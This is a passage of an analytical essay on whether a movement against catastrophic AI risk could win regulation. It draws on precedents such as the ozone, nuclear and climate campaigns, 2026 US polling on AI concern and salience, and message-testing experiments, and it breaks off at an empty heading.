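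Even for revolutions, the 3.5% rule is only a tendency. Chenoweth, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), points out that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. The original campaigns were not aiming for the threshold. Their crowds came from organisation and wide support, so a group that gets the same crowd some other way may not get the same result.

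The climate group Extinction Rebellion adopted the 3.5% rule. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020), a sympathetic critique by one of its members, quotes the American branch's claim that governments facing protests by 3.5% of the population "inevitably concede or collapse". But Matthews found that the dataset behind the rule contains no nonviolent campaign from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand, and no campaign for ordinary social or environmental legislation in a Western democracy. When asked in 2016 whether the pattern held for such causes, Chenoweth, who proposed the rule, said nobody knew yet.

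There are good reasons to doubt that findings about campaigns to topple rulers apply to campaigns for regulation. A huge crowd can topple a ruler because soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and the campaign has then won. A campaign for regulation needs officials to write a rule, hire inspectors and take companies to court for years. Elected governments can also cope with a crowd without violence, by adopting a few of its demands or giving its leaders jobs. In *Protests Like No Kings Can Only Go So Far to Stem Authoritarianism*, Brechenmacher and Joshi (2026) conclude from other countries where democracy has eroded that mass protest has to feed into an electoral strategy even when the cause is resisting authoritarianism, which is much closer to the original data than AI is.

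A climate strike in New Zealand came close to a direct test. About 170,000 people, 3.5% of the population, joined it on 27 September 2019, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch declared that this was enough to change the world. Parliament passed a Zero Carbon Act about six weeks later, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike can't explain why the bill existed.

### Four campaigns side by side

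Campaigns against a global technological danger resemble a movement to manage AI risk more closely than revolutions do. The table compares four such campaigns. CFCs are chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, and ICAN is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

| | Ozone layer | Nuclear freeze | Nuclear ban treaty | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
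| First warning | 1974: paper on CFCs by Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 1945: Franck Report, by atomic scientists, on a coming arms race | 1945: Franck Report | 1965: science advisers' report to President Johnson |
| First mass organisation | 1986: joint demand by 79 environmental groups | 1981: national freeze campaign | 2007: ICAN | 1989: Climate Action Network |
| First binding rule | 1987: Montreal Protocol | No freeze; nearest is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 2017: Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1997: Kyoto Protocol |
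| Who had to comply | Almost all major producing and consuming countries | United States and Soviet Union | States that joined, none of them nuclear-armed | Developed countries that ratified, so not the United States |
| What opened the way | Substitutes and the discovery of the ozone hole | A new Soviet leader | Non-nuclear governments and a majority vote at the UN | A 1992 framework treaty, and targets for rich countries only |
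| Years from warning to rule | 13 | 42 | 72 | 32 |
| Years from organisation to rule | 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Each rule's date is when it was signed or adopted. Several entered into force much later, including the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2021.

Other starting points would change the intervals a lot. Consumers were boycotting spray cans more than a decade before the 79 groups made their joint demand, so one year greatly understates how long the ozone movement took. The climate movement gained its mass following after the first rule. Greta Thunberg's protest began 21 years after Kyoto, and the student strikes drew more than two million people in March 2019 and seven million that September.

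The fastest route from warning to international rule took 13 years. Counting from the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the same pace would bring an international rule on AI in 2036, well after the 2028 and 2029 deadlines some advocates have in mind. But national rules on part of a problem can come much sooner than treaties. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, four years after the first warning, and the EU's AI Act may be a similar case.

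### Ozone: few producers and something else to sell

CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* how Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and a ban on cosmetic sprays. The industry fought back, and one trade magazine suggested that the two scientists were Soviet agents. But SC Johnson, which made household sprays, switched from CFCs to other propellants and advertised against its competitors. Almost every other American spray maker had also switched by the time of the 1978 ban.

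Regulators acted on incomplete evidence. The UN Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012) notes that several countries banned CFCs in sprays while ozone depletion was still an unproven theory. Worldwide use kept growing despite these early bans. In 1981, instruments at Antarctic stations recorded an ozone loss of roughly 20%, but none of the scientists published that year's results. A British team finally raised the alarm in May 1985, two months after governments had signed a convention that set no limits on CFCs but gave them a framework for adding limits later.

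The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in major ozone-depleting chemicals from 1986 levels, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Its trade barriers gave non-member countries a reason to join, and governments then strengthened it repeatedly. By 2017 they had phased out 99% of the chemicals it controlled.

According to Dialogue Earth, very little of this was due to public pressure. In a poll from the winter of 1987–88, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and under half of Americans expressed serious concern. The article credits technology. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980 and later saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Rapid Transition Alliance adds that DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and backed the protocol partly because it had developed alternatives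 after the American ban on sprays and could export them to Europe.

The poll is decent evidence that the treaty did not depend on voters making ozone a priority. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s, when boycotts helped create the market that made DuPont's calculation possible. The ozone case therefore counts against the view that binding rules always need an electoral threat, and almost as much against the view that public pressure is useless.

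Like CFCs, AI has a small number of producers. It also has companies that might profit from regulation, and DuPont's example suggests that their self-interest need not discredit the rule. But CFCs had substitutes. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for under two dollars a kilogram. That was cheap enough for a refrigerator maker to switch and still sell refrigerators. A company told not to build superintelligence has nothing comparable to sell instead. The analogy is better for narrower rules such as required safety tests, because a company can still sell a model that passes.

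### Nuclear arms: rivals who fear falling behind

The nuclear freeze campaign had the public support that the ozone campaign lacked. It began when Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and voters approved the idea in most of the states where it was on the ballot that autumn. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze, and neither superpower adopted one.

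Four years later the two governments agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, which in one respect went further than the campaign had asked. The campaign's admirers think it pushed President Reagan towards negotiation. Sceptics credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, after the campaign had peaked. Both could be right, but a movement can't plan on success if it depends on a particular person coming to power in a rival country.

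Wider research suggests that the freeze campaign was unlucky in its subject as well as its timing. Amenta and colleagues list military matters and issues with very large political or material stakes among those that movements find hardest to influence. One study in their review found that antiwar protest had no effect on military spending. Making AI a matter of national security in order to get it taken seriously might win over hawks in Congress, but it would also move the issue into a field where public pressure has usually achieved little.

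ICAN instead worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons and wanted a ban. They negotiated at the UN under majority voting, so the nuclear powers could not veto the text. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty may add to the stigma on the weapons over time, but it fails the delivery test because it doesn't bind the governments whose conduct creates the danger. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same defect.

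Frontier AI, like nuclear arms, raises the fear of falling behind a rival. The difference is that private companies build AI for paying customers, and a government can regulate those companies at home without a treaty. A national movement can therefore win regulation on its own, though opponents will say that each win helps China.

### Climate: costs for everyone

The climate movement is the one AI campaigners most often want to copy. It is enormous and has made the issue impossible for most governments to ignore, but getting them to accept obligations has been harder. By June 2020, 1,732 jurisdictions with a combined population of 820 million had declared a climate emergency, according to Matthews, but a declaration doesn't require anybody to burn less coal. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for developed countries only, and the United States never ratified it.

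Cutting emissions is difficult largely because nearly everything depends on fossil fuels. It means changing how people heat their homes, travel and farm, so the costs fall on voters as well as oil companies, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Rules on frontier AI would at present fall mainly on a few companies and their investors, which makes the rules easier to enforce but gives those companies a strong reason to fight them. This advantage may not last. As more businesses come to depend on frontier models, a rule that delays or withdraws one will cost more people money, and the politics of AI will become more like the politics of climate.

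The climate movement's division of labour between disruptive and moderate groups may be easier to copy than its size. Transformer describes how Insulate Britain blocked major roads, became unpopular and declared that it had failed. Based on its research, Social Change Lab still credits the group with raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Social Change Lab studies protest and may be inclined to see it working. If it's right, counting only what the most disruptive group won would understate what protest achieved.

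### The trouble with picking examples

People can support almost any view of AI by choosing the right precedent, so those who want a treaty cite ozone and those who think treaties are hopeless cite nuclear weapons. The four cases here include disappointments, which reduces this bias, but all four movements were big enough to be remembered. Comparisons rarely include campaigns that collapsed after two years with a few hundred members, even though that may be the most likely outcome for a new group. Gamson's random sample was meant to include such groups, but it covers a period that ended in 1945.

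A feature that successful campaigns share is evidence that it helped only if the failed campaigns mostly lacked it. Several successful campaigns held large rallies, but so did the nuclear freeze campaign. By this test, substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals look more important than the protests against them, because neither nuclear arms nor fossil fuels had a replacement that the main producers were keen to sell in the 1980s. Four cases are still far too few to separate the effect of substitutes from everything else that made ozone different.

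### Signs that came early

In the ozone case, the most telling early signs involved someone giving something up. Oregon banned CFC sprays before the federal government did. SC Johnson changed its products while most of its industry was still attacking the science, and DuPont was patenting a substitute years before it supported a treaty. For the nuclear ban, the sign was that governments adopted the campaign's demand and did the diplomatic work themselves, although these governments had no nuclear weapons to give up.

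The nearest equivalent to SC Johnson would be a frontier company that accepted a costly, enforceable limit on its own models and then campaigned to have it applied to everyone. Letting evaluators into the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, is a smaller step, since the evaluators cannot stop a release. Framework agreements are a more ambiguous sign. The ozone convention led to binding limits in about two and a half years, but the 1992 climate convention took about five and a half to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which achieved far less.

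Crowds and headlines are poorer signs of a movement's progress. In the mid-1980s, American students built replica shantytowns on their campuses to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic got wide media coverage, which students elsewhere took as a sign that it worked, so it spread quickly. Matthews describes a later study which found that colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them.

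## What surveys show about public and official concern

Polls in 2026 regularly report majorities of 60 to 80 percent, so AI campaigners seem to have a worried majority of Americans behind them, which governments did not have when they agreed to the ozone treaty. These polls measure what people agree with when a pollster raises the subject. The support test also depends on salience and on willingness to switch votes, give money or turn up because of the issue.

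### Agreement when asked

The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,277 US adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. This figure doesn't measure how many people worry about catastrophe, because respondents could have taken "serious harm" to mean extinction, lost jobs or hacked companies. The timing may also have raised the figure, since an Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

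Ipsos asked about catastrophe more directly in a six-day poll of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, that ended on 5 October. Among those voters, 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The share was roughly the same in August 2025. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, as Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported. The wording and samples differ a little, but the share seems to have barely moved after three years of more powerful models and then a summer of AI agents hacking companies.

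Some other measures of agreement have been nearly as flat. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same as in 2023 but up from 38% in 2022. Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. But in Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who said AI would do more harm than good "when it comes to your day-to-day life" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

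Overall concern in Pew's surveys has stayed flat since 2023 because it rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell 14 points. Democrats are now the more worried party. The gap between the parties is smaller than in 2023, but it has widened again since 2025.

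These figures are all American. Ipsos' *AI Monitor*, an international survey, describes the United States as an outlier because its people are very nervous about AI and have little trust, apparently in their government's ability to regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that optimism about AI products rose across the countries Ipsos surveyed between 2022 and 2025, though not in every one. Australians' answers are closer to Americans'. In Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), which surveyed 2,010 Australian adults in January 2026, 66% of women and 59% of men said AI was being introduced too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of Americans said the same of AI's advance in February.

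### Salience

Estimates of the share of American voters to whom AI matters range from about 1% to 81%, depending on how much the pollster makes it compete with other issues. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but respondents could agree with that without giving up any other priority.

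In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Even 44% overstates AI's priority, because voters rated each issue separately and the average voter called about eight of them very important (the percentages for all 16 add up to 823).

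Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to pick the five issues most important for the president and Congress to focus on. *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (Navigator Research, 2025) reports that 7% chose AI and 57% chose inflation, based on about 1,000 registered voters interviewed from 4 to 8 December. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) put AI at 16% the following September, and it reached 21% about a year after the December reading. This is the most encouraging trend in the polling for anyone who wants a movement. Agreement hardly changed over the period, but the share ranking AI in their top five roughly tripled.

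Gallup's question is a harder test still, because it asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. About 1% name AI, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. More salient issues, such as health care, score much higher on a similar question from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About four in ten people named health care when they could give up to five issues without a list, according to AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

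Climate also has low salience, despite decades of organising and some of the largest protests in history. In Pew's list, 41% of voters rated environment and climate policy very important, slightly fewer than for AI. Climate divided the parties more, with 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters rating it very important, compared with 54% and 34% for AI.

### Catastrophe among the other worries

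People who name AI as a priority may be thinking about jobs or a nearby data centre rather than catastrophic risk. According to the CeSIA essay, no neutral poll had directly ranked catastrophic risk against nearer dangers by mid-2026, so the essay compares polls by different companies. In August 2024, 66% of respondents told Pew they were highly concerned about misinformation, 57% about loss of human connection, 56% about jobs and 55% about bias. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The comparison is weak because the two companies asked different questions almost a year apart.

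Reuters/Ipsos polls are more useful because the same people answer questions about several dangers. In August 2025, 77% feared that AI could cause political chaos, which would partly cover deepfakes, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In the October 2026 poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, 22 points more than saw a risk to humankind. This gap may be wider than in 2025 because of the new wording, since it is easier to call something a threat to workers than to predict permanent mass unemployment.

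Loss of control ranks higher among public concerns when survey questions describe it mildly. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But "human control" covers a misbehaving chatbot as well as an AI takeover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards the economy when they had to pick between AI disrupting the economy and AI escaping human control. Existential risk, a starker idea, came last in Seismic's poll.

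Electricity bills and other local costs come up mainly in questions about data centres, so they are hard to rank against other concerns. But they clearly provoke strong feelings. In Pew's midterm survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 43% disliked such leaders "a lot".

All this fits the idea that people worry first about AI's effects on their own lives and second about catastrophe. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. Seismic's 2025 report, *On the Razor's Edge*, is nearly the only systematic work the head of CeSIA knows of on how to persuade people of AI risk. He thinks its findings may favour Sherman's "side roads", which start from jobs or mental health.

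In two 2026 polls, young people were more pessimistic about AI than older people but less likely to call regulation urgent, which should worry organisers who hope for a youth movement. Early in the year, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have on the country, and 53% of those under 30 expected a negative one, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, 69% of those under 30 called federal regulation urgent, compared with 84% of the oldest group. Perhaps young people expect less from government, though each poll included at most a couple of hundred of them.

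### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Support for slower or more careful development appears overwhelming in some polls and modest in others. The difference may come from who sponsored each poll. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, commissioned the survey in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), and Fox News, a conservative broadcaster, published *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, asked a similar question in June 2026. The table compares their results with answers to two questions from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026. The last column excludes respondents who gave no preference.

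| Poll | Choice offered | Caution | Speed | No preference | Caution, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% | none reported | 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the world | 73% | 23% | 4% | 76% |
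| Narrative Strategies, 1,033 registered voters | Move carefully to manage risks, or quickly to lead the world | 68% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% | 13% | 32% | 81% |
| Demand Progress, 2,000 adults | More oversight even if progress is slower, or faster progress even with less oversight | 54% | 23% | 23% | 70% |

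The campaign group's poll found the least support for caution and Fox News's found the most, the opposite of what we would expect if sponsors had simply skewed results toward their own views. Most of the variation comes from people without an opinion, and excluding them narrows the range from 54–80% to 70–81%. A solid majority of Americans with an opinion therefore want more caution, while up to a third of Americans have no settled opinion.

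Sponsors can still influence results by choosing what to ask and what to publicise. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, keeps a list of polls favourable to regulation. One of those polls included a reason for regulation in its wording, and 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. This is evidence against public support for shutting down AI altogether. It is weaker evidence against support for a ban on superintelligence, because someone could want to keep today's chatbots but oppose building anything far more capable. But answers about superintelligence depend heavily on how the pollster defines it. Even at NeurIPS, the biggest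 gathering of AI researchers, a third didn't know what "AGI" stands for, according to the CeSIA essay.

Agreement also shrinks when questions get closer to how a pause would work. In Fox News's May poll, only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% preferred that it act alone. Six in ten Democrats took one side and six in ten Republicans took the other. In the December poll, voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. An advocate who cites the 80% who favor careful development still has to explain which of these regulators they support.

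### Willingness to vote on it

Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Respondents didn't have to weigh guardrails against other issues, because the question doesn't mention taxes, abortion or anything else the candidates disagree about. A Republican who prefers guardrails can give that answer and still never consider voting for a Democrat.

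Such a majority might have little effect on an election. Suppose 100,000 voters are split evenly between a candidate who wants stricter AI rules and one who opposes them. Of these voters, 73% prefer stricter rules, but only 1%, or 1,000 people, care enough to vote based on AI policy. If those 1,000 have the same opinions as everyone else, 730 want stricter rules and 270 don't. Half of each group already backs the candidate they agree with, so 365 people switch to the candidate who wants stricter rules and 135 switch to the opponent. The first candidate gains a net 230 votes and wins by 460, a margin of less than half a percentage point, although stricter rules have a 46-point lead in public opinion.

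If 16% of the district voted on AI, the margin would move by more than seven points by the same arithmetic, enough to frighten most politicians. This shift also depends on the candidates disagreeing about AI, and Bores and Lasher did not disagree about New York's AI safety law.

In July 2026, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026). A party could win over those who agree with neither, but until one tries, they have no obvious way to vote on their concern about AI. A truck driver in Minnesota said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

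Surveys taken around the midterms don't show how many people acted on their concern about AI. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, found that they favored the progressive position on AI by double digits. But they also favored the progressive position on nearly every other major issue by double digits, so AI could have been the reason for their vote or just another issue on which they agreed.

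### Officials and AI safety leaders

There is much less evidence about officials. Apart from its author's guesses, the CeSIA essay has only a count of members of Congress who have talked publicly about AGI or loss of control. When the count stood at 39, it was well balanced, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. It doesn't show how many other members are privately worried, or have looked into the matter and dismissed it.

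Officials' public remarks could overstate or understate their concern about AI risk. Dean Ball said after the AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI and hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Where that is true, officials may avoid the subject out of politeness or because they don't believe such AI is coming. An anonymous survey of ministers' advisers and legislative staff, repeated every year with the same questions, would help show which. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of respondents said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

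AI safety leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. This suggests that the policy community now thinks it needs political support, but it does not show that the community has any.

### What a poll can't measure

Few of these questions mention a downside that respondents would feel. "Slower AI progress" is abstract, but a majority of Americans told Navigator in September that they use AI at least once a day. Nobody knows how many would still favour strict rules that made their chatbot more expensive or kept the next one from coming out. A better question would state such a downside, so that pollsters could see how much of the majority remained.

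People can also support regulation while distrusting whoever is offering it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said the rules proposed by the AI industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protected the public. A frontier company that asked to be regulated might therefore put off some of the people who want regulation most.

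Single polls are also noisy. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and early October 2026, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%, during weeks full of alarming news about AI. Some of the change may be chance, since a sample of about 1,000 has a margin of error of roughly three points, but it is a good reason not to read too much into a poll taken just after an incident. National samples also can't show whether the few people who vote on AI live in districts where they could decide the result.

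### Readings for and against the support test

On these figures, catastrophic AI risk does not yet pass the support test. Agreement is high, but salience is still low and nobody has shown that many people would change their vote. The clearest sign of progress would be about a third of voters in Navigator's series putting AI among their top five issues, the share the fifth-ranked issue had in December 2025, and keeping it there through a year without a national election. Another would be 5% of Americans naming AI in Gallup's open question, if a good share of them mentioned loss of control or weapons. An even better sign would be a poll in which many voters said they would abandon their own party's candidate over rules on frontier AI, and still said so after hearing what they would have to give up under those rules.

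It would count as failure if Navigator's series fell back towards 7% once the fights over data centres died down. It would also count as failure if AI's salience kept rising but catastrophe stayed at the bottom of the list of worries, because politicians could then satisfy voters by dealing with jobs and electricity bills. The party gap in Pew's midterm survey was 20 points for AI and 51 for climate. If AI's gap grows to match climate's, the issue could become very important to one party's voters and still have no chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate.

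## Experiments on what turns concern into action

Polls can show how many people are worried, but not what would get them to act. Experiments can help campaigners find that out. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or an unrelated text, then compare what they do afterwards. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between them comes from the messages, because nobody chose which text to read.

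### Which harms move people

The most relevant experiment for AI campaigners is a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The Lab preregistered the trial, recording its analysis plan before it had any results, and describes it in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The trial compared 11 arguments about AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by superintelligence. Environmental damage made people most willing to act and extinction least. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower than environmental damage.

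The Lab turned willingness to act into an index on which environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the top argument scored exactly 100, the index probably rates the arguments relative to one another, which can make small differences in willingness look large. The score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Comparisons between individual arguments are rough. If equal groups each read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers, and chance alone could make the signing rates for two arguments differ by up to seven percentage points. So the top and bottom of the ranking are more believable than the order in the middle.

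Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the researchers randomised the arguments, not the emotions, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. The finding does fit the argument that came first. A data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, so angry neighbours can take their objections to officials, whereas no company has to face a comparable public hearing before it trains a more capable model. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, campaigners lost a council vote on a Meta data centre in December 2021. They carried on through local elections and the national parliament, and Meta dropped the project the following July.

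*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most overall. The paper, whose authors work in advocacy and communications, gives three reasons for extinction's poor result. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they struggle to imagine change that keeps speeding up, and a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue and nothing for the reader to do. Campaigners can at least address the last problem by giving the reader something to do.

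Both tests came before the alarming news of summer 2026. That September, almost one in four Britons, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, told the polling firm Opinium that warnings of a threat to humanity had made them use AI less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The poll relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour and had no comparison group, and using a chatbot less puts no pressure on a government. Still, this is a large response to the kind of message that ranked last in March. Opinion shifted even during the trial, with participants' written answers showing more anger about child safety in the week when the press was full of reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was making fake sexual images of real people.

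### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Critics such as O'Sullivan say that talk of catastrophe leads to neglect of people AI already harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses existential-risk talk as "speculative ideology" and argues that job losses, bias and concentrated computing power need governing now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out one version of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In this version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from those harms. Both premises are open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and AI companies still worry about immediate harms because these damage their brands.

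In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether people who start to worry about extinction from AI worry less about its current harms. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe and did not lower concern about current harms.

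This is good evidence against the charge as it applies to individual readers, but weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracing where grants, staff and parliamentary hearings went. The experiment also doesn't show that the extra concern about catastrophe led anyone to act.

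### Messengers and parties

Warnings from AI executives may persuade only one side of American politics. The first round of Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, and conservatives did not. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives or doubted the danger, but the result doesn't show which.

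Respondents supported all six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One policy would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and another would tighten export controls on AI chips. A campaign for rules like these may not need to convince people of the danger first, but it would still need to make them care enough to act, because agreeing with a policy takes little effort.

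Other experiments found that the messenger made little difference. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and his co-authors, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies by about the same amount whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes moved views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the author as an AI or a human expert had no effect, though most participants believed the labels.

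Many Americans have no settled opinion on slowing AI, so their views on it may be about as easy to change as their views on student athletes. That could change once the parties take clear sides. A useful experiment would attribute the same rule on frontier AI to President Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody, and measure how much of the present agreement between the parties remained.

### From a changed mind to a signature

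It is much easier to change someone's opinion than to get them to act on it. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports another preregistered trial by Social Change Lab, with 3,493 British adults. The trial compared five messages defending the right to protest with an unrelated text, using more than 30 versions of each message so that the result wouldn't depend on particular wording. All five made attitudes to protest rights more positive. Three also increased people's stated willingness to act. Only one increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by two percentage points.

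The message that worked gave examples of successful protests, though it changed attitudes least of the five. A message about companies using the courts to shut down protest changed views of the current restrictions most, mainly by making people angry, but did not increase clicks. This complicates the Lab's earlier finding that anger was associated with action on AI. The usual slogans about protest as a right under threat made people no more willing to act than unrelated text, so campaigns that choose their messages by instinct may choose ineffective ones.

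An increase of two percentage points means 20 extra people click the link for every thousand who read the message. Leicht pictures a senator meeting 5,000 committed activists. At this rate, a campaign would have to reach 250,000 readers to get 5,000 extra clicks, and clicking a link takes much less commitment than activism. The estimate is also uncertain. If the six groups in the trial were equal in size, each had about 580 people, so the estimate rests on about a dozen extra clicks.

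Conversation can be far more effective, at least on a screen. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, AI models tried to persuade participants to take actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. Petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that changing people's attitudes went together with getting them to act. However, study participants had agreed to the conversation, while a voter at home can refuse to talk. AI safety groups may also be reluctant to recruit with the technology they warn about.

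Climate researchers have found that messages achieve less as the action gets harder. One experiment tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions did the most to encourage people to share information, raising their intention to do so by 12.1%. But none of the 11 approaches increased the work people put into an effortful tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

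The best message also depends on which action a campaign wants. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared 17 approaches with 7,624 participants. Emphasising social relevance worked best for getting people to share news articles and petitions, while getting them to think about the future worked best for donating, volunteering and changing their own habits. The second result is mildly encouraging for campaigns about future dangers, since it suggests that a distant harm can still move people to act.

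### How long persuasion lasts

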